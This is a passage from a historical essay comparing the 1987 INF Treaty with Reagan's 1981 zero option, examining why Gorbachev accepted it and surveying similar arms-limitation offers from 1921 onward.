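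The next morning Gorbachev gave way on Asia. Neither side would have intermediate-range missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could keep 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States 100 on its own territory. British and French forces would not count, and Moscow and Washington would freeze shorter-range missiles and then negotiate about them. A hundred warheads meant 33 SS-20s, and a year later the Soviet Union still had 162 of the missiles in Asia. After listing his concessions, Gorbachev asked when the United States would start making its own.

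Gorbachev most wanted a concession on SDI, Reagan's missile defence programme. At the final session he offered to halve both sides' strategic weapons within five years and eliminate the rest by the end of 1996. The first cut would include the SS-18, the heavy Soviet missile that particularly worried Washington. In return, both governments would promise not to withdraw from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for ten years and to test the space components of missile defences only in laboratories. The treaty strictly limited such defences.

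Reagan accepted the ten years but not the restriction to laboratories, which he thought would break a promise to the American public. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev said he would sign "in two minutes" if Reagan agreed to ban tests in space. Reagan asked whether Gorbachev would really give up a historic agreement over one word. They parted without signing anything, and the deal on intermediate-range missiles lapsed too, because Gorbachev had made it part of the same package.

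Brezhnev had refused to trade existing missiles for planned ones, yet Gorbachev was now making deep cuts in existing weapons depend on limits to SDI, an American research programme for a system nobody had built. The parallel with the zero option is not exact, because the United States would also have made large cuts and could have continued SDI in the laboratory. But the unbuilt system clearly mattered a great deal to Gorbachev, since he gave up an agreement he badly wanted when he could not get those limits.

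Gorbachev had more reason to worry about SDI as the number of missiles fell. A hypothetical defence that could stop 1,000 warheads would make little difference against 10,000, but it could stop most of a force of 1,500. Gorbachev said he could not let the United States take SDI into space while the Soviet Union was destroying its offensive weapons. Reagan answered that a defence would threaten nobody once the missiles were gone, and he offered to share it. He compared it to a gas mask kept in case somebody built missiles again, a comparison Gorbachev said he had heard perhaps ten times already.

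Haig, by then out of office, argued in a February 1987 speech, published as *The Future of Deterrence* (Haig, 1987), that the Soviets could not be expected to trade their advantage in intercontinental missiles for SDI, a research programme with unforeseeable results. He had raised a similar objection to the zero option in 1981. But four months before the speech, Gorbachev had offered to halve the SS-18 force. A week after it, he was using the SS-20s as a bargaining chip against SDI, which the United States had only begun to study. He told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that Moscow needed the missiles "to delay the deployment of SDI", according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987).

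### A separate agreement

At the same Politburo meeting, with the Geneva talks making no progress, Gorbachev decided to give up that bargaining chip. On 28 February 1987 he announced that Moscow would sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles "without delay", on the terms discussed at Reykjavik. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1987) contains the text of his statement. He also dropped an earlier demand that Britain and France freeze their nuclear forces, as Press reported. But he still made cuts in strategic weapons conditional on keeping weapons out of space.

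Reagan welcomed the change, and on 4 March his negotiators presented a draft treaty. The main difficulty was now shorter-range missiles, which could reach between 500 and 1,000 km. The Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of them and the United States none. Reagan wanted a "right to equality" with the Soviet total, as he put it on 27 March (Reagan Library, 1987). This would allow the United States to deploy missiles it did not yet have.

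The United States could make shorter-range missiles by removing a stage from the Pershing II. Yuli Vorontsov, the chief Soviet negotiator, objected to Nitze that the Americans could later restore the missile's range. He also asked how Moscow could defend an agreement that removed the Pershing IIs but changed nothing in practice. Nitze suggested bringing forward talks on eliminating shorter-range missiles.

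Gorbachev offered to do that when George Shultz, Haig's successor as secretary of state, visited Moscow in April. The National Security Archive (2019) suggests that Shultz probably had no authority to accept. Gorbachev also agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile the Soviets called the Oka. Soviet officials said it could fly only 400 km, which would have put it outside the treaty.

The SS-23 concession angered the Soviet military. Savranskaya and Blanton show that Gorbachev discussed it with Shultz before Akhromeyev joined the meeting. The defence minister, Marshal Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". However, a Soviet document from October 1987 put the missile's actual range at up to 600 km with a modified version. The 400 km figure was the range at which Soviet crews had tested it, so Shultz had good reason to insist on the concession.

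NATO governments debated the second zero heatedly before accepting it in June. Margaret Thatcher was the most doubtful. On 22 July Gorbachev extended both zeros to Asia, giving up the 100 warheads he had reserved for the region at Reykjavik. People called the result the "global double zero".

That left 72 older Pershings that belonged to West Germany but would have carried American warheads. The United States refused to negotiate about an ally's missiles. After a private appeal from Reagan, Kohl promised on 26 August to dismantle them once the superpowers had scrapped theirs. According to the US Defense Department, this was a unilateral West German declaration and not part of the treaty.

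Moscow and Washington agreed in principle in September, but Soviet negotiators then tried again to link the missiles to SDI, Rowny recalled. He counted 36 unresolved issues in late October. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987.

### The treaty compared with the 1981 offer

| | Offer of November 1981 | Treaty of December 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet intermediate-range missiles | destroy all, about 600 in place | destroy all, 470 deployed |
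| American intermediate-range missiles | cancel 572 planned | destroy all, 429 deployed |
| Shorter-range missiles | left out | destroy all; 387 Soviet and no American ones deployed |
| Soviet missiles in Asia | included | included |
| British and French forces | left out | left out |
| Aircraft and sea-based weapons | left out | left out |
| Inspections | limits to be "verifiable" | exchange of data and 13 years of on-site inspections |

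The treaty's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (Federation of American Scientists) lists the missiles each government declared as of 1 November 1987. Its lists of bases show 405 deployed SS-20s, 243 of them in the European part of the Soviet Union. The other 65 missiles in the Soviet total were older types. The United States had 120 Pershing IIs in West Germany, including 12 spares, and 309 cruise missiles in four countries, with none yet in the Netherlands.

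These figures add up to 1,280 Soviet warheads and 429 American ones, about three to one. The 1981 offer would have exchanged about two Soviet warheads for each planned American one. Moscow therefore accepted a worse ratio than it had rejected, and it gave up its shorter-range missiles as well. It also got nothing in return for leaving out the British and French forces, which Brezhnev and Andropov had insisted on counting.

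The two countries destroyed more missiles than they had deployed, because the treaty also covered missiles in storage. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, of which 889 were intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range. The United States destroyed 846, of which 677 were intermediate-range and 169 shorter-range. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, as Harahan (2019) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

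Inspections caused less disagreement than in the early 1980s, when Moscow had regarded American proposals as a way to study its weapons. In March 1987 it accepted inspection at any time and in any place, then proposed going further than Washington was ready to. By July it had agreed in principle that each side would exchange data, let the other watch it destroy missiles and allow on-site inspections, according to the official American account, *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987). Inspections continued until June 2001, long after the missiles were gone, and the ban lasted until 2019.

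The ban also applied to missiles with conventional warheads, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Weinberger had wanted to keep some of these, but Reagan overruled him. A complete ban made inspection easier because inspectors didn't have to determine what kind of warhead a missile carried.

### Unequal cuts to an equal limit

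Kvitsinsky had complained to Nitze during the first missile talks that American proposals were aimed only at the Soviet Union, because only the Soviet Union had the missiles. Vorontsov made a similar complaint about strategic weapons in February 1987. Nitze answered that sides that started from unequal positions did not have to remain unequal.

That is a reasonable defence of unequal cuts, but it applies equally to the 1981 offer and the treaty, since both set the limit at zero. They differed in what the United States gave up. By 1987 the American missiles were in Europe, so Soviet leaders knew what they would get in exchange for their own, whereas in 1981 they could not be sure the American missiles would ever arrive.

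The two sides could now also disarm together. The treaty required both to start reducing their missiles when it took effect on 1 June 1988 and to finish within three years. If the Americans had stopped halfway, the Soviets could have stopped too. The 1981 offer could not provide this safeguard.

The two sides had also become more alike in how they could go back on the bargain, since each would have had to build new missiles. But Vorontsov's complaint about shortened Pershings shows that Moscow still worried about a concession the Americans could easily undo.

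The Soviet Union still gave up far more, destroying three warheads for every one the United States destroyed, and Gorbachev acknowledged the imbalance when he defended the double zero to the Politburo in July. The 1981 offer had a further problem, because the Soviet Union would have destroyed weapons while the United States would only have changed its plans.

The deal on shorter-range missiles came closer to the trade proposed in 1981. Moscow gave up 387 deployed missiles, while Washington gave up the right to deploy its own and scrapped some it had in storage. Moscow also gained from Kohl's separate promise to dismantle the West German Pershings. The American plan to deploy was unusually credible because the United States could have converted the Pershing IIs already in West Germany instead of developing a new missile.

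### Western objections to zero

As zero became likely, some of the strongest objections came from the West. Haig argued in his February speech that NATO needed the new missiles for its own defence and should not trade them for a single Soviet system. He said this was why he had opposed the zero option in 1981, though he had given other reasons at the time. He thought shorter-range Soviet missiles could take over the SS-20's targets and SS-20s left in Asia could return in a crisis. He wanted NATO to continue its deployment and accept reductions only if they also dealt with the new short-range missiles and the Soviet advantage in conventional forces.

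The double zero removed the SS-20s from Asia and eliminated the Soviet missiles most able to replace them in Europe, but it did nothing about the Soviet army. It also removed the American missiles that were supposed to link Europe's defence to the American arsenal. Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that she had "always had mixed feelings" about the zero option, as Barton notes in Gassert and colleagues' volume.

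Some of the alarm was really about Reykjavik, where Reagan had discussed giving up all ballistic missiles and even all nuclear weapons. In Moscow in early February, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger told Akhromeyev that this would be dangerous while the Soviet Union was stronger in conventional forces. Reagan's own military advisers had doubts too. *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter* (Wilson, 2025) describes newly released records in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the United States could eliminate ballistic missiles by 1996 without more risk or without more cost, but not both. The treaty itself left both superpowers with their intercontinental missiles.

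Reagan told critics in December that the treaty did not deprive Europe of nuclear protection (Los Angeles Times, *Treaty Fears Groundless, Reagan Says*). He was right that NATO still had nuclear weapons on aircraft and submarines, as well as the British and French forces. Whether these were enough depended on NATO's main reason for wanting the missiles, which could have been to answer the SS-20 or to strengthen the link with the American arsenal.

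Haig's argument, like Quinlan's before it, implies that NATO was making a real sacrifice. Supporters of Moscow saw the bargain differently. In *On the Zero Option*, Stathopoulos (1987), who chaired the Canadian Communist Party's peace committee, called it a great Soviet compromise because it would leave British and French missiles in place.

Some Western critics wanted to make up for the loss by bringing other nuclear weapons into Europe or modernising those already there. After the Washington summit, Gorbachev called such demands "dangerous tendencies".

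## Why Moscow changed its position

By the time Moscow accepted the zero option, the American missiles were in Europe and the Soviet Union had a new leader. Former officials and historians disagree about which of these changes mattered more. Some give more weight to the Soviet economy, Western peace movements or growing doubts about SDI.

The table shows the size of the American force and the Soviet position at each date. The January 1986 figure is what American officials had expected to have in place by then. The October 1986 figure comes from Soviet staff papers that Holloway introduces in *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik*.

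| | Soviet leader | American missiles in Europe | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Brezhnev | none | no American missiles |
| End of 1983 | Andropov | 41 | no talks |
| End of 1984 | Chernenko | about 100 | no missile talks until March 1985 |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev | about 236 | zero in Europe, with conditions |
| October 1986 | Gorbachev | 332 | zero in Europe and 100 warheads in Asia, if Washington limited SDI |
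| December 1987 | Gorbachev | 429 | zero everywhere |

Konstantin Chernenko, who led the Soviet Union for 13 months between Andropov and Gorbachev, never offered anything close to zero. Gorbachev offered zero for Europe within ten months of taking office, which suggests that the change of leader mattered. But the American force had more than doubled in the meantime, and that might have made any Soviet leader more willing to bargain. The dates alone don't show how much each cause mattered, and Soviet leaders' private discussions are better evidence.

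### The American missiles

George H. W. Bush gave the simplest explanation in 1992: "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." Wittner, who quotes him, notes that some historians, including John Lewis Gaddis, have taken a similar view. According to *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), people who credit Reagan with a winning strategy cite two of his directives from 1982 and early 1983, which called for building up American strength, pushing back Soviet expansion and encouraging change inside the Soviet empire. The directives are good evidence of what Reagan wanted but little evidence of why Moscow gave way.

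Beth Fischer, as summarised by Gassert and colleagues, sees no conflict between Reagan's military build-up and the zero option. In her view, he abhorred nuclear weapons and wanted to force Moscow to negotiate deep cuts.

Soviet leaders denied that American power had intimidated them. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving ambassador in Washington, wrote that "Reagan's belligerence backfired" and made Moscow dig in for a long confrontation. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, broadly agree with him. Dobrynin's account fits the walkout of 1983 well.

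Gorbachev was much more willing to admit that he feared the Pershing II. In *Gorbachev's View of the SS–20s* (1995), an extract from his memoirs, he compares the missile to a pistol held to the Soviet Union's head. He recalls asking experts at a defence installation near Moscow what could stop a Pershing attack and learning that the country had no defence against one.

Gorbachev's fear of the Pershing II was real at the time. On 4 October 1986, he privately told officials preparing for Reykjavik that the missile was "a gun pressed to our temple". He used almost the same image in his memoirs, where he had a motive to exaggerate the danger because critics at home were accusing him of having given away too much. American specialists such as MacEachin, however, thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to wipe out the Soviet leadership.

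Gorbachev said the flight time was five minutes at most, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues attribute the difference to the Warsaw Pact's weaker early warning, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes, leaving Soviet leaders only the rest of the flight time to react.

The deployment therefore explains why Gorbachev wanted a trade, and it also helped him win his generals' support. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet military supported the treaty because it removed the American missiles with the shortest flight times, although many officers opposed giving up their own shorter-range missiles.

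The timing of Gorbachev's January 1986 proposal only partly supports the view that NATO's missile deployment changed Moscow's position. The Pershing II force was due to reach full strength at the end of 1985, just before the proposal, which fits that view better than the arrival of the first missiles in 1983 does. But Akhromeyev's officers had largely prepared the proposal by the middle of 1985. Gorbachev also thought he had to hurry, because he doubted that NATO would give up its new advantage once all the missiles were in place.

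### Second thoughts about the SS-20

Gorbachev called the SS-20 deployment an "unforgivable adventure" and wrote that his predecessors had given in to the arms industry without considering how the West would respond. After the Cold War, Vitaly Kataev, an official in the Communist Party's defence industry department, said the defence minister and three party secretaries had made the decision without expert advice, under pressure from missile designers and factories. Neither man was present when it was made, but both said the arms industry had pushed for the missile.

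Gromyko's opinion is more telling, because he was foreign minister when Moscow deployed the SS-20 and had defended the deployment to Haig. At a Politburo meeting on 8 October 1986, he called it "a major error in our European policy", according to a Der Spiegel report that National Review reprinted. He also warned against a complete reversal. Gorbachev told the same meeting that Moscow could no longer judge its security by arithmetic alone.

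Scrapping three warheads for every American one made no sense by numbers alone, but the Soviet Union would lose little by giving up the SS-20s if all they had done was bring Pershing IIs within minutes' flight of Moscow. In the acceptance condition, deployment raised p, the chance that the American missiles would arrive in Europe, to 1, and Gorbachev's reassessment lowered D, the value of the Soviet missiles.

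Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser in 1986, thought the change in Moscow's position extended beyond one missile. In January 1986 he wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had decided to end the arms race because "no one will attack us even if we disarm totally". In later memoirs he regarded the plan that had prompted this entry mainly as propaganda by the military.

Some of the new thinking predated Gorbachev's leadership. Soviet war plans required troops to advance 150 km a day through Europe. In studies in 1968 and 1972, a General Staff research institute found that troops could not advance even 50 km across a nuclear battlefield, and that most of them would die of radiation. By the mid-1970s military planners understood that a nuclear war in Europe would cancel out the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Party doctrine still required their official scenarios to end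 in victory, so the General Staff kept this conclusion to itself.

These studies came before the SS-20 deployment but did not prevent it. New ideas mattered only once a leader was willing to act on them, and Savranskaya and Blanton describe the three leaders before Gorbachev as decrepit, sick and dying. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, likewise thinks Gorbachev's personality and plans for reform mattered at least as much as outside pressure.

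The staff papers of October 1986 are the best evidence that Gorbachev himself made a difference. One paper still argued that a worldwide zero would force the Soviet Union into "unilateral disarmament", the charge Brezhnev had made in 1981, although its main concern was now the missiles in Asia. It also called an American proposal to limit each side to 200 warheads unfair, because Moscow would have to cut 1,165 and Washington only 132.

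Another paper, which Holloway thinks corresponds to a draft by Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats, advised against zero in Europe. It favored keeping 33 SS-20s there, with 100 warheads, while the Americans kept 25 cruise missile launchers and removed every Pershing II. It calculated that with zero, and no limit on British and French forces, NATO would have twice as many medium-range nuclear weapons in Europe as the Soviet Union by 1995. Moscow would also have no missiles of this class in Europe, only bombers.

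With more than 300 American missiles in Europe, the officials responsible for the Soviet position still drafted a recommendation for something other than zero. Chernyaev advised Gorbachev to propose zero in Europe instead and to leave British and French forces out of the proposal. Gorbachev rejected the draft and took most of Chernyaev's advice. The officials' recommendation is hard to reconcile with the view that the deployment by itself compelled Moscow to accept zero.

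The same paper shows how much the deployment may have changed those officials' position. In 1983 Kvitsinsky had insisted on "572 or nothing" and wanted to keep 120 SS-20s. Three years later, the cautious option was to keep 33 SS-20s in Europe and accept about 100 American cruise missiles.

### The cost of the arms race

Gorbachev told the Politburo on 8 October that the arms race was overloading the economy. According to Chernyaev's notes from the same period, he warned that if Moscow made no concessions, the United States would draw it into a race "beyond our strength". In a later article for Russia in Global Affairs, he wrote that military spending had reached 25 to 30 per cent of gross domestic product in some years, five or six times the share in NATO countries.

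Economic strain gave Gorbachev a reason to want arms agreements but had not yet forced him to cut back. Reagan complained in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that the Soviet strategic build-up had not slowed between June 1985 and May 1986.

The missile treaty could not save much money either. It covered only 3 or 4 per cent of existing nuclear arsenals, the Soviet Union had already paid to develop the SS-20, and destroying missiles was expensive. Gorbachev hoped to save more by preventing the next stage of the arms race. He also wanted to halve strategic weapons, and he saw the missile treaty as a first step towards this. The economy helps to explain why he would make large concessions for an agreement, but not why intermediate-range missiles came first.

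### Peace movements and scientists

Wittner mostly credits a worldwide citizens' campaign against nuclear weapons for the arms agreements of the period. History News Network's *Did Reagan's Military Build-Up Really Lead to Victory in the Cold War?* quotes Gorbachev as saying that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations. Gorbachev was courting Western opinion and had good reason to overstate the movement's influence, but Zubok also accepts that it influenced him.

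The timing counts against the claim that protesters forced Moscow to change its position. The peace movement was strongest in 1983, when it failed to stop NATO's missile deployment, and Gorbachev took power more than a year later. Its influence on him must have come mainly through its ideas. The movement may also have delayed an agreement at first. Gorbachev suspected that earlier Soviet leaders had expected it to obstruct NATO's response to the SS-20, a calculation he called "more than naive". If they did expect this, the protests gave them a reason to hold out.

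Scientists influenced Soviet views of SDI. Two prominent Soviet scientists, Evgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, did not believe the system would work. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) says Gorbachev's scientists had told him before the Reykjavik summit that multiple warheads and decoys could defeat such a defence easily and cheaply.

It is less clear how much of this came from abroad. American physicists and engineers at Stanford, Cornell and elsewhere had published detailed criticism of SDI, but Kataev later regretted that Soviet specialists had paid too little attention to it. The staff papers of October 1986 contain little technical criticism of the programme, though one includes a forecast that there would be no full-scale defence in space until after 2010 and that some warheads would get through even then.

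### Why Moscow dropped the link in February 1987

Gorbachev had urged the Politburo in March 1986 to "stop being afraid of SDI", but in October he let the Reykjavik agreement collapse over it. On 30 October the Politburo discussed a softer position that would allow tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton argue that Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, partly because of the scientists and partly because two summits had made the United States seem less threatening.

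Andrei Sakharov, a physicist and dissident whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, also argued for dropping the link. At an international forum in Moscow, he called for quick progress on arms control even if it meant a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. The writer Frances FitzGerald credits this speech with changing Soviet policy, but Savranskaya and Blanton find that Gorbachev's internal documents point to other people.

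Gorbachev still had some worries about SDI, as his remarks to the Politburo on 26 February showed. Doubts about whether SDI would work made it less risky to give up the missiles as a bargaining chip, but he had heard those doubts before Reykjavik and had not acted on them then.

The most direct evidence for the date is a memorandum that Alexander Yakovlev, a close adviser, sent Gorbachev on 25 February. Yakovlev was reporting on a visit by prominent Americans, including the former cabinet members Kissinger, Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown. Some of them had told Akhromeyev that the arms talks would make no progress while Moscow insisted on a single package.

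Yakovlev's argument was mainly about American politics. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran and aid to Nicaraguan rebels, had weakened Reagan, and the right was strong in his administration. If Moscow wanted any agreement before he left office, it had to make a major new offer soon. The Soviet Union was also due to resume nuclear testing on 26 February, and Yakovlev thought a dramatic announcement would limit the damage to its image in Europe.

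Gromyko formally proposed the change at the Politburo the next day, although Gorbachev and his senior colleagues had probably settled it beforehand. The National Security Archive notes that Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, followed Yakovlev's reasoning closely, and that Yakovlev did not base his case on Soviet security or SDI. The best-documented foreign influence on the decision therefore came from former American officials, at least one of whom thought Reagan had offered too much at Reykjavik.

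In May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defences and landed near Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister, Sokolov, who had called the SS-23 concession a crime, with a more loyal one, which helped him control his generals.

Gorbachev also needed the United States to stand by its own proposal. Gassert and colleagues suggest there might have been no treaty without Reagan's consistent wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which few of his advisers shared. They also emphasise the trust that developed between the two men. There was still little trust at Reykjavik, where the Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told Nitze that the American plan for missile defence required "an exceptional level of trust". By 1987 Moscow could rely on inspections as well.

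### What other leaders might have done

Gorbachev, who later accepted terms less favorable to Moscow, might have been more willing than Brezhnev to accept the zero option in 1981. If he had valued the SS-20 as little then as he did by 1986, he might have thought it worth giving up to cancel an American deployment that was still in doubt.

Nobody can show that Gorbachev would have valued the SS-20 as little in 1981 as he did later. He told The Moscow Times (2012) that the Soviet leadership had come to see its deployment as a mistake because it allowed the United States to install Pershing IIs within what he called a five-minute flight of Moscow. In 1981 there were no Pershing IIs in Europe, and West European voters might still have kept them out, so Gorbachev would have had the same reason as Brezhnev to wait for the parliamentary votes. He would also have had to persuade the Soviet military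 to scrap its missiles when no American missiles would be destroyed in return.

The evidence that Andropov would have accepted zero after the deployment is even weaker. He responded to the first missiles by leaving the talks, and he died in February 1984, less than three months after they arrived. Chernenko's government agreed to new negotiations, so Moscow's return to talks did not depend on Gorbachev. But Chernenko's government did not offer to scrap all the SS-20s in Europe.

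If Andropov had lived, he might eventually have accepted a small American force, as Soviet officials were prepared to do in October 1986. This is uncertain, because those officials worked for Gorbachev and had just dropped the demand to limit British and French forces. Their preferred terms resembled a smaller version of the compromise that Nitze and Kvitsinsky worked out in 1982.

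## Similar offers before and after, 1921 to 2026

American missiles reached Europe less than two years before Gorbachev took power, so the missile case alone cannot show how much a rival's answer depends on whether the planned weapons are likely to be deployed. Governments made similar offers before and afterwards, offering to give up weapons that ranged from nearly finished warships to a warhead that no ally had firmly agreed to accept.

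### Half-built battleships in 1921

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships in competition with one another. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington by telling each country which ships it should scrap. He also proposed that none of them start a new capital ship, the largest class of warship, for ten years.

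Hughes offered to scrap 15 American capital ships under construction. His government had already spent more than $330 million on them. Two were afloat, and The Spectator (1921) reported that some of the ships were 60 to 80 per cent complete. The table follows the plan in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921).

| | New ships to scrap or cancel | Older ships to scrap | Total tonnage in Hughes's count | Further planned ships, not counted |
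|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15 | 15 | about 846,000 | none |
| Britain | 4 | 19 | about 583,000 | none |
| Japan | 7 | 10 | about 449,000 | 8 |

Hughes had to decide how much credit to give for planned ships. He credited Britain with the full tonnage of its four new ships, which it had not begun but had spent money on. He also gave Japan credit for two battle cruisers that it had not started but had gathered material for. He gave no credit for eight more ships that were only on Japan's programme.

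By that standard, the Pershing IIs and cruise missiles would have counted in 1981. But the United States needed host governments' consent to deploy the missiles, which it didn't need from anyone abroad to finish its battleships.

The battleships had opponents at home too. Senator William Borah had campaigned since late 1920 to cut naval building, and Congress might not have paid to finish every ship. But British and Japanese leaders could see that the hulls were already being built, so it would have been risky for them to count on Congress to leave the ships unfinished.

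Arthur Balfour, the chief British delegate, accepted the plan in principle three days after Hughes presented it, according to The Spectator (1921). The plan allowed Japan three tons of capital ships for every five American and five British, which EBSCO describes as roughly the existing balance. But Japanese naval officers wanted 70 per cent of the American total rather than the plan's 60. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew that Japan would settle for 60.

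Japan also refused to give up the *Mutsu*, a battleship it regarded as finished and had built partly with public donations. It kept the ship under the treaty of February 1922. In exchange, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain was free to build two. The United States also promised not to strengthen its fortifications in much of the western Pacific.

Hughes had said that the sacrifices should be "commensurate", and the United States gave up more tonnage than anyone else, so Brezhnev's later complaint applies much less to his offer. But the firmness of the American programme may not be the whole explanation. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) attributes the plan's popularity to the reaction against armaments that usually follows a great war.

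### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with uranium mining. No country could veto the punishment of violators. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had.

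In this case the United States, which made the offer, had the weapon, and the Soviet Union had only a programme to build one. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its programme early, while the United States kept its bombs until the later stages. In the meantime only one side would have had the weapon, as under Brezhnev's freeze of 1982.

Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate, replied within a week with a proposal that reversed the order. Governments would ban the bomb, destroy any they had within three months, and work out the controls separately. Each country wanted the other to take the larger risk first. Their knowledge would also have remained unequal, because American scientists would still have known how to make a working bomb and Soviet scientists would never have made one.

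The Soviet programme was far more advanced than most American officials believed. Stalin had ordered a crash effort in August 1945, but General Leslie Groves, who had run the American wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. Officials who accepted his estimate had little reason to improve the American terms to stop such a distant threat.

The UN commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could go no further without Soviet consent. Soviet physicists had started their first reactor five days before the vote, and they tested a bomb in August 1949. A better American estimate of Soviet progress might not have produced an agreement, since Stalin was determined to have the bomb and deeply hostile to foreign inspectors, but it would have shown Washington that its monopoly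 was losing value over time.

### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty of 1972

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, a system of radars and nuclear-armed interceptors designed mainly to protect American missile silos. The Soviet Union was already building a defence around Moscow. Safeguard was unpopular with many scientists and with people who lived near the proposed sites, and an amendment to stop it failed in the Senate that August on a tied vote. Nitze and a young Richard Perle had both worked to win support for it.

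Supporters argued that the United States needed Safeguard as something to trade in the coming arms talks. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 amendment reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its 64 launchers around Moscow. The United States gave up a barely begun site in Montana and completed one in North Dakota. In October 1975, a day after the North Dakota site became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to close it.

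Safeguard was therefore a real example of a weapon that was more useful in negotiations than in service. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he could not have negotiated the agreement if he had lost the Senate vote. That is plausible, but Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to want a treaty. A race in missile defences would have been very expensive, and American technology gave the United States a good chance of winning it. American officials had also been telling them for years that defences would only lead both sides to build more missiles.

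The treaty was easier to accept than the zero option because neither side had to scrap much. In the acceptance condition, D, the value of the weapons the rival must give up, was close to zero, so Moscow could have found the deal worthwhile even if it thought Congress would probably cancel most of Safeguard.

### Carter's proposal of March 1977

Carter took office in 1977 hoping that a quick agreement on intercontinental weapons would open the way to much deeper cuts, according to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996). In March he sent Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, to Moscow with two proposals. One was "a comprehensive package of agreements", as Carter (1977) described it in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*. The other would have confirmed the limits already agreed and left the disputed weapons for later.

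The comprehensive proposal would have cut the Soviet Union's heavy missiles, the largest in either arsenal, from 308 to 150. It would also have limited each country to 550 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, the number the United States had. Neither side could have deployed a new type of land-based missile, so the United States would have cancelled the MX, a planned missile with ten warheads. A lower limit on total launchers would also have required the United States to give up some existing weapons, but its largest concession was the MX, which was not flight-tested until 1983.

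Soviet officials answered much as Brezhnev would later answer Reagan. Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, warned Vance on 21 March that neither proposal offered a real basis for agreement and that the comprehensive one looked even worse than the other, according to his record of the conversation (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1977). After the talks in Moscow, Vance told reporters that Brezhnev considered the comprehensive proposal "one-sided and unfair" (transcript, American Presidency Project).

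The Soviets also had a grievance unrelated to the MX. In 1974 Brezhnev had agreed with President Gerald Ford at Vladivostok on the outline of a treaty, and Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977) notes that Soviet officials thought Carter was going back on that agreement. Brezhnev might have refused to reopen it even if the MX had been ready to deploy.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 let the Soviet Union keep all 308 of its heavy missile launchers and allowed each side one new type of land-based missile, so the United States could go ahead with the MX. The Soviet Union agreed to cut its heavy missiles by half, to 154, in the START treaty of 1991. As with the Pershing IIs, this concession came after the United States had deployed the weapon, in this case 50 MX missiles, but also after Gorbachev had come to power. START also required large American cuts,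 so it is hard to say what the MX contributed.

### The neutron bomb, 1977 to 1978

NATO wanted the neutron bomb to stop Soviet tanks. The programme caused an uproar in Western Europe after the Washington Post revealed it in June 1977. By early 1978 American officials had worked out a plan with the allies that closely resembled the later dual-track decision. The United States would produce the weapon but offer not to deploy it if the Soviet Union stopped deploying the SS-20. If Moscow refused, NATO would deploy the weapon in about two years.

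Carter abandoned the plan before NATO could announce it, and the Soviet Union kept deploying SS-20s. He deferred production of the neutron bomb on 7 April 1978 because no European government had clearly committed itself to accepting it. The decision infuriated Schmidt, who had taken political risks to support the bomb.

Later that month Brezhnev promised that the Soviet Union would not build neutron weapons unless the United States did. Carter replied, probably correctly, that the promise meant nothing because the weapon was for use against massed tanks, and the Soviet Union didn't need it since it had most of the tanks.

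One risk of accepting such an offer is that the proposer will later revive the cancelled programme. Soviet officials assessing the zero option had just seen Reagan restart a weapon that Carter had set aside. In August 1981, three months before he proposed the zero option, Reagan ordered production of the neutron bomb, although he kept the finished weapons in the United States. Carter had only deferred the bomb and had made no agreement with Moscow, so Reagan broke no promise.

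The failed neutron bomb plan also influenced how NATO handled its new missiles. Burr lists the neutron bomb "fiasco" among the pressures that led the Carter administration to take European worries about the SS-20 seriously. An American paper of April 1979 warned that some allies might try to make the new deployment depend on the outcome of arms talks, which the dual-track decision was partly meant to avoid.

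### The end of the INF Treaty

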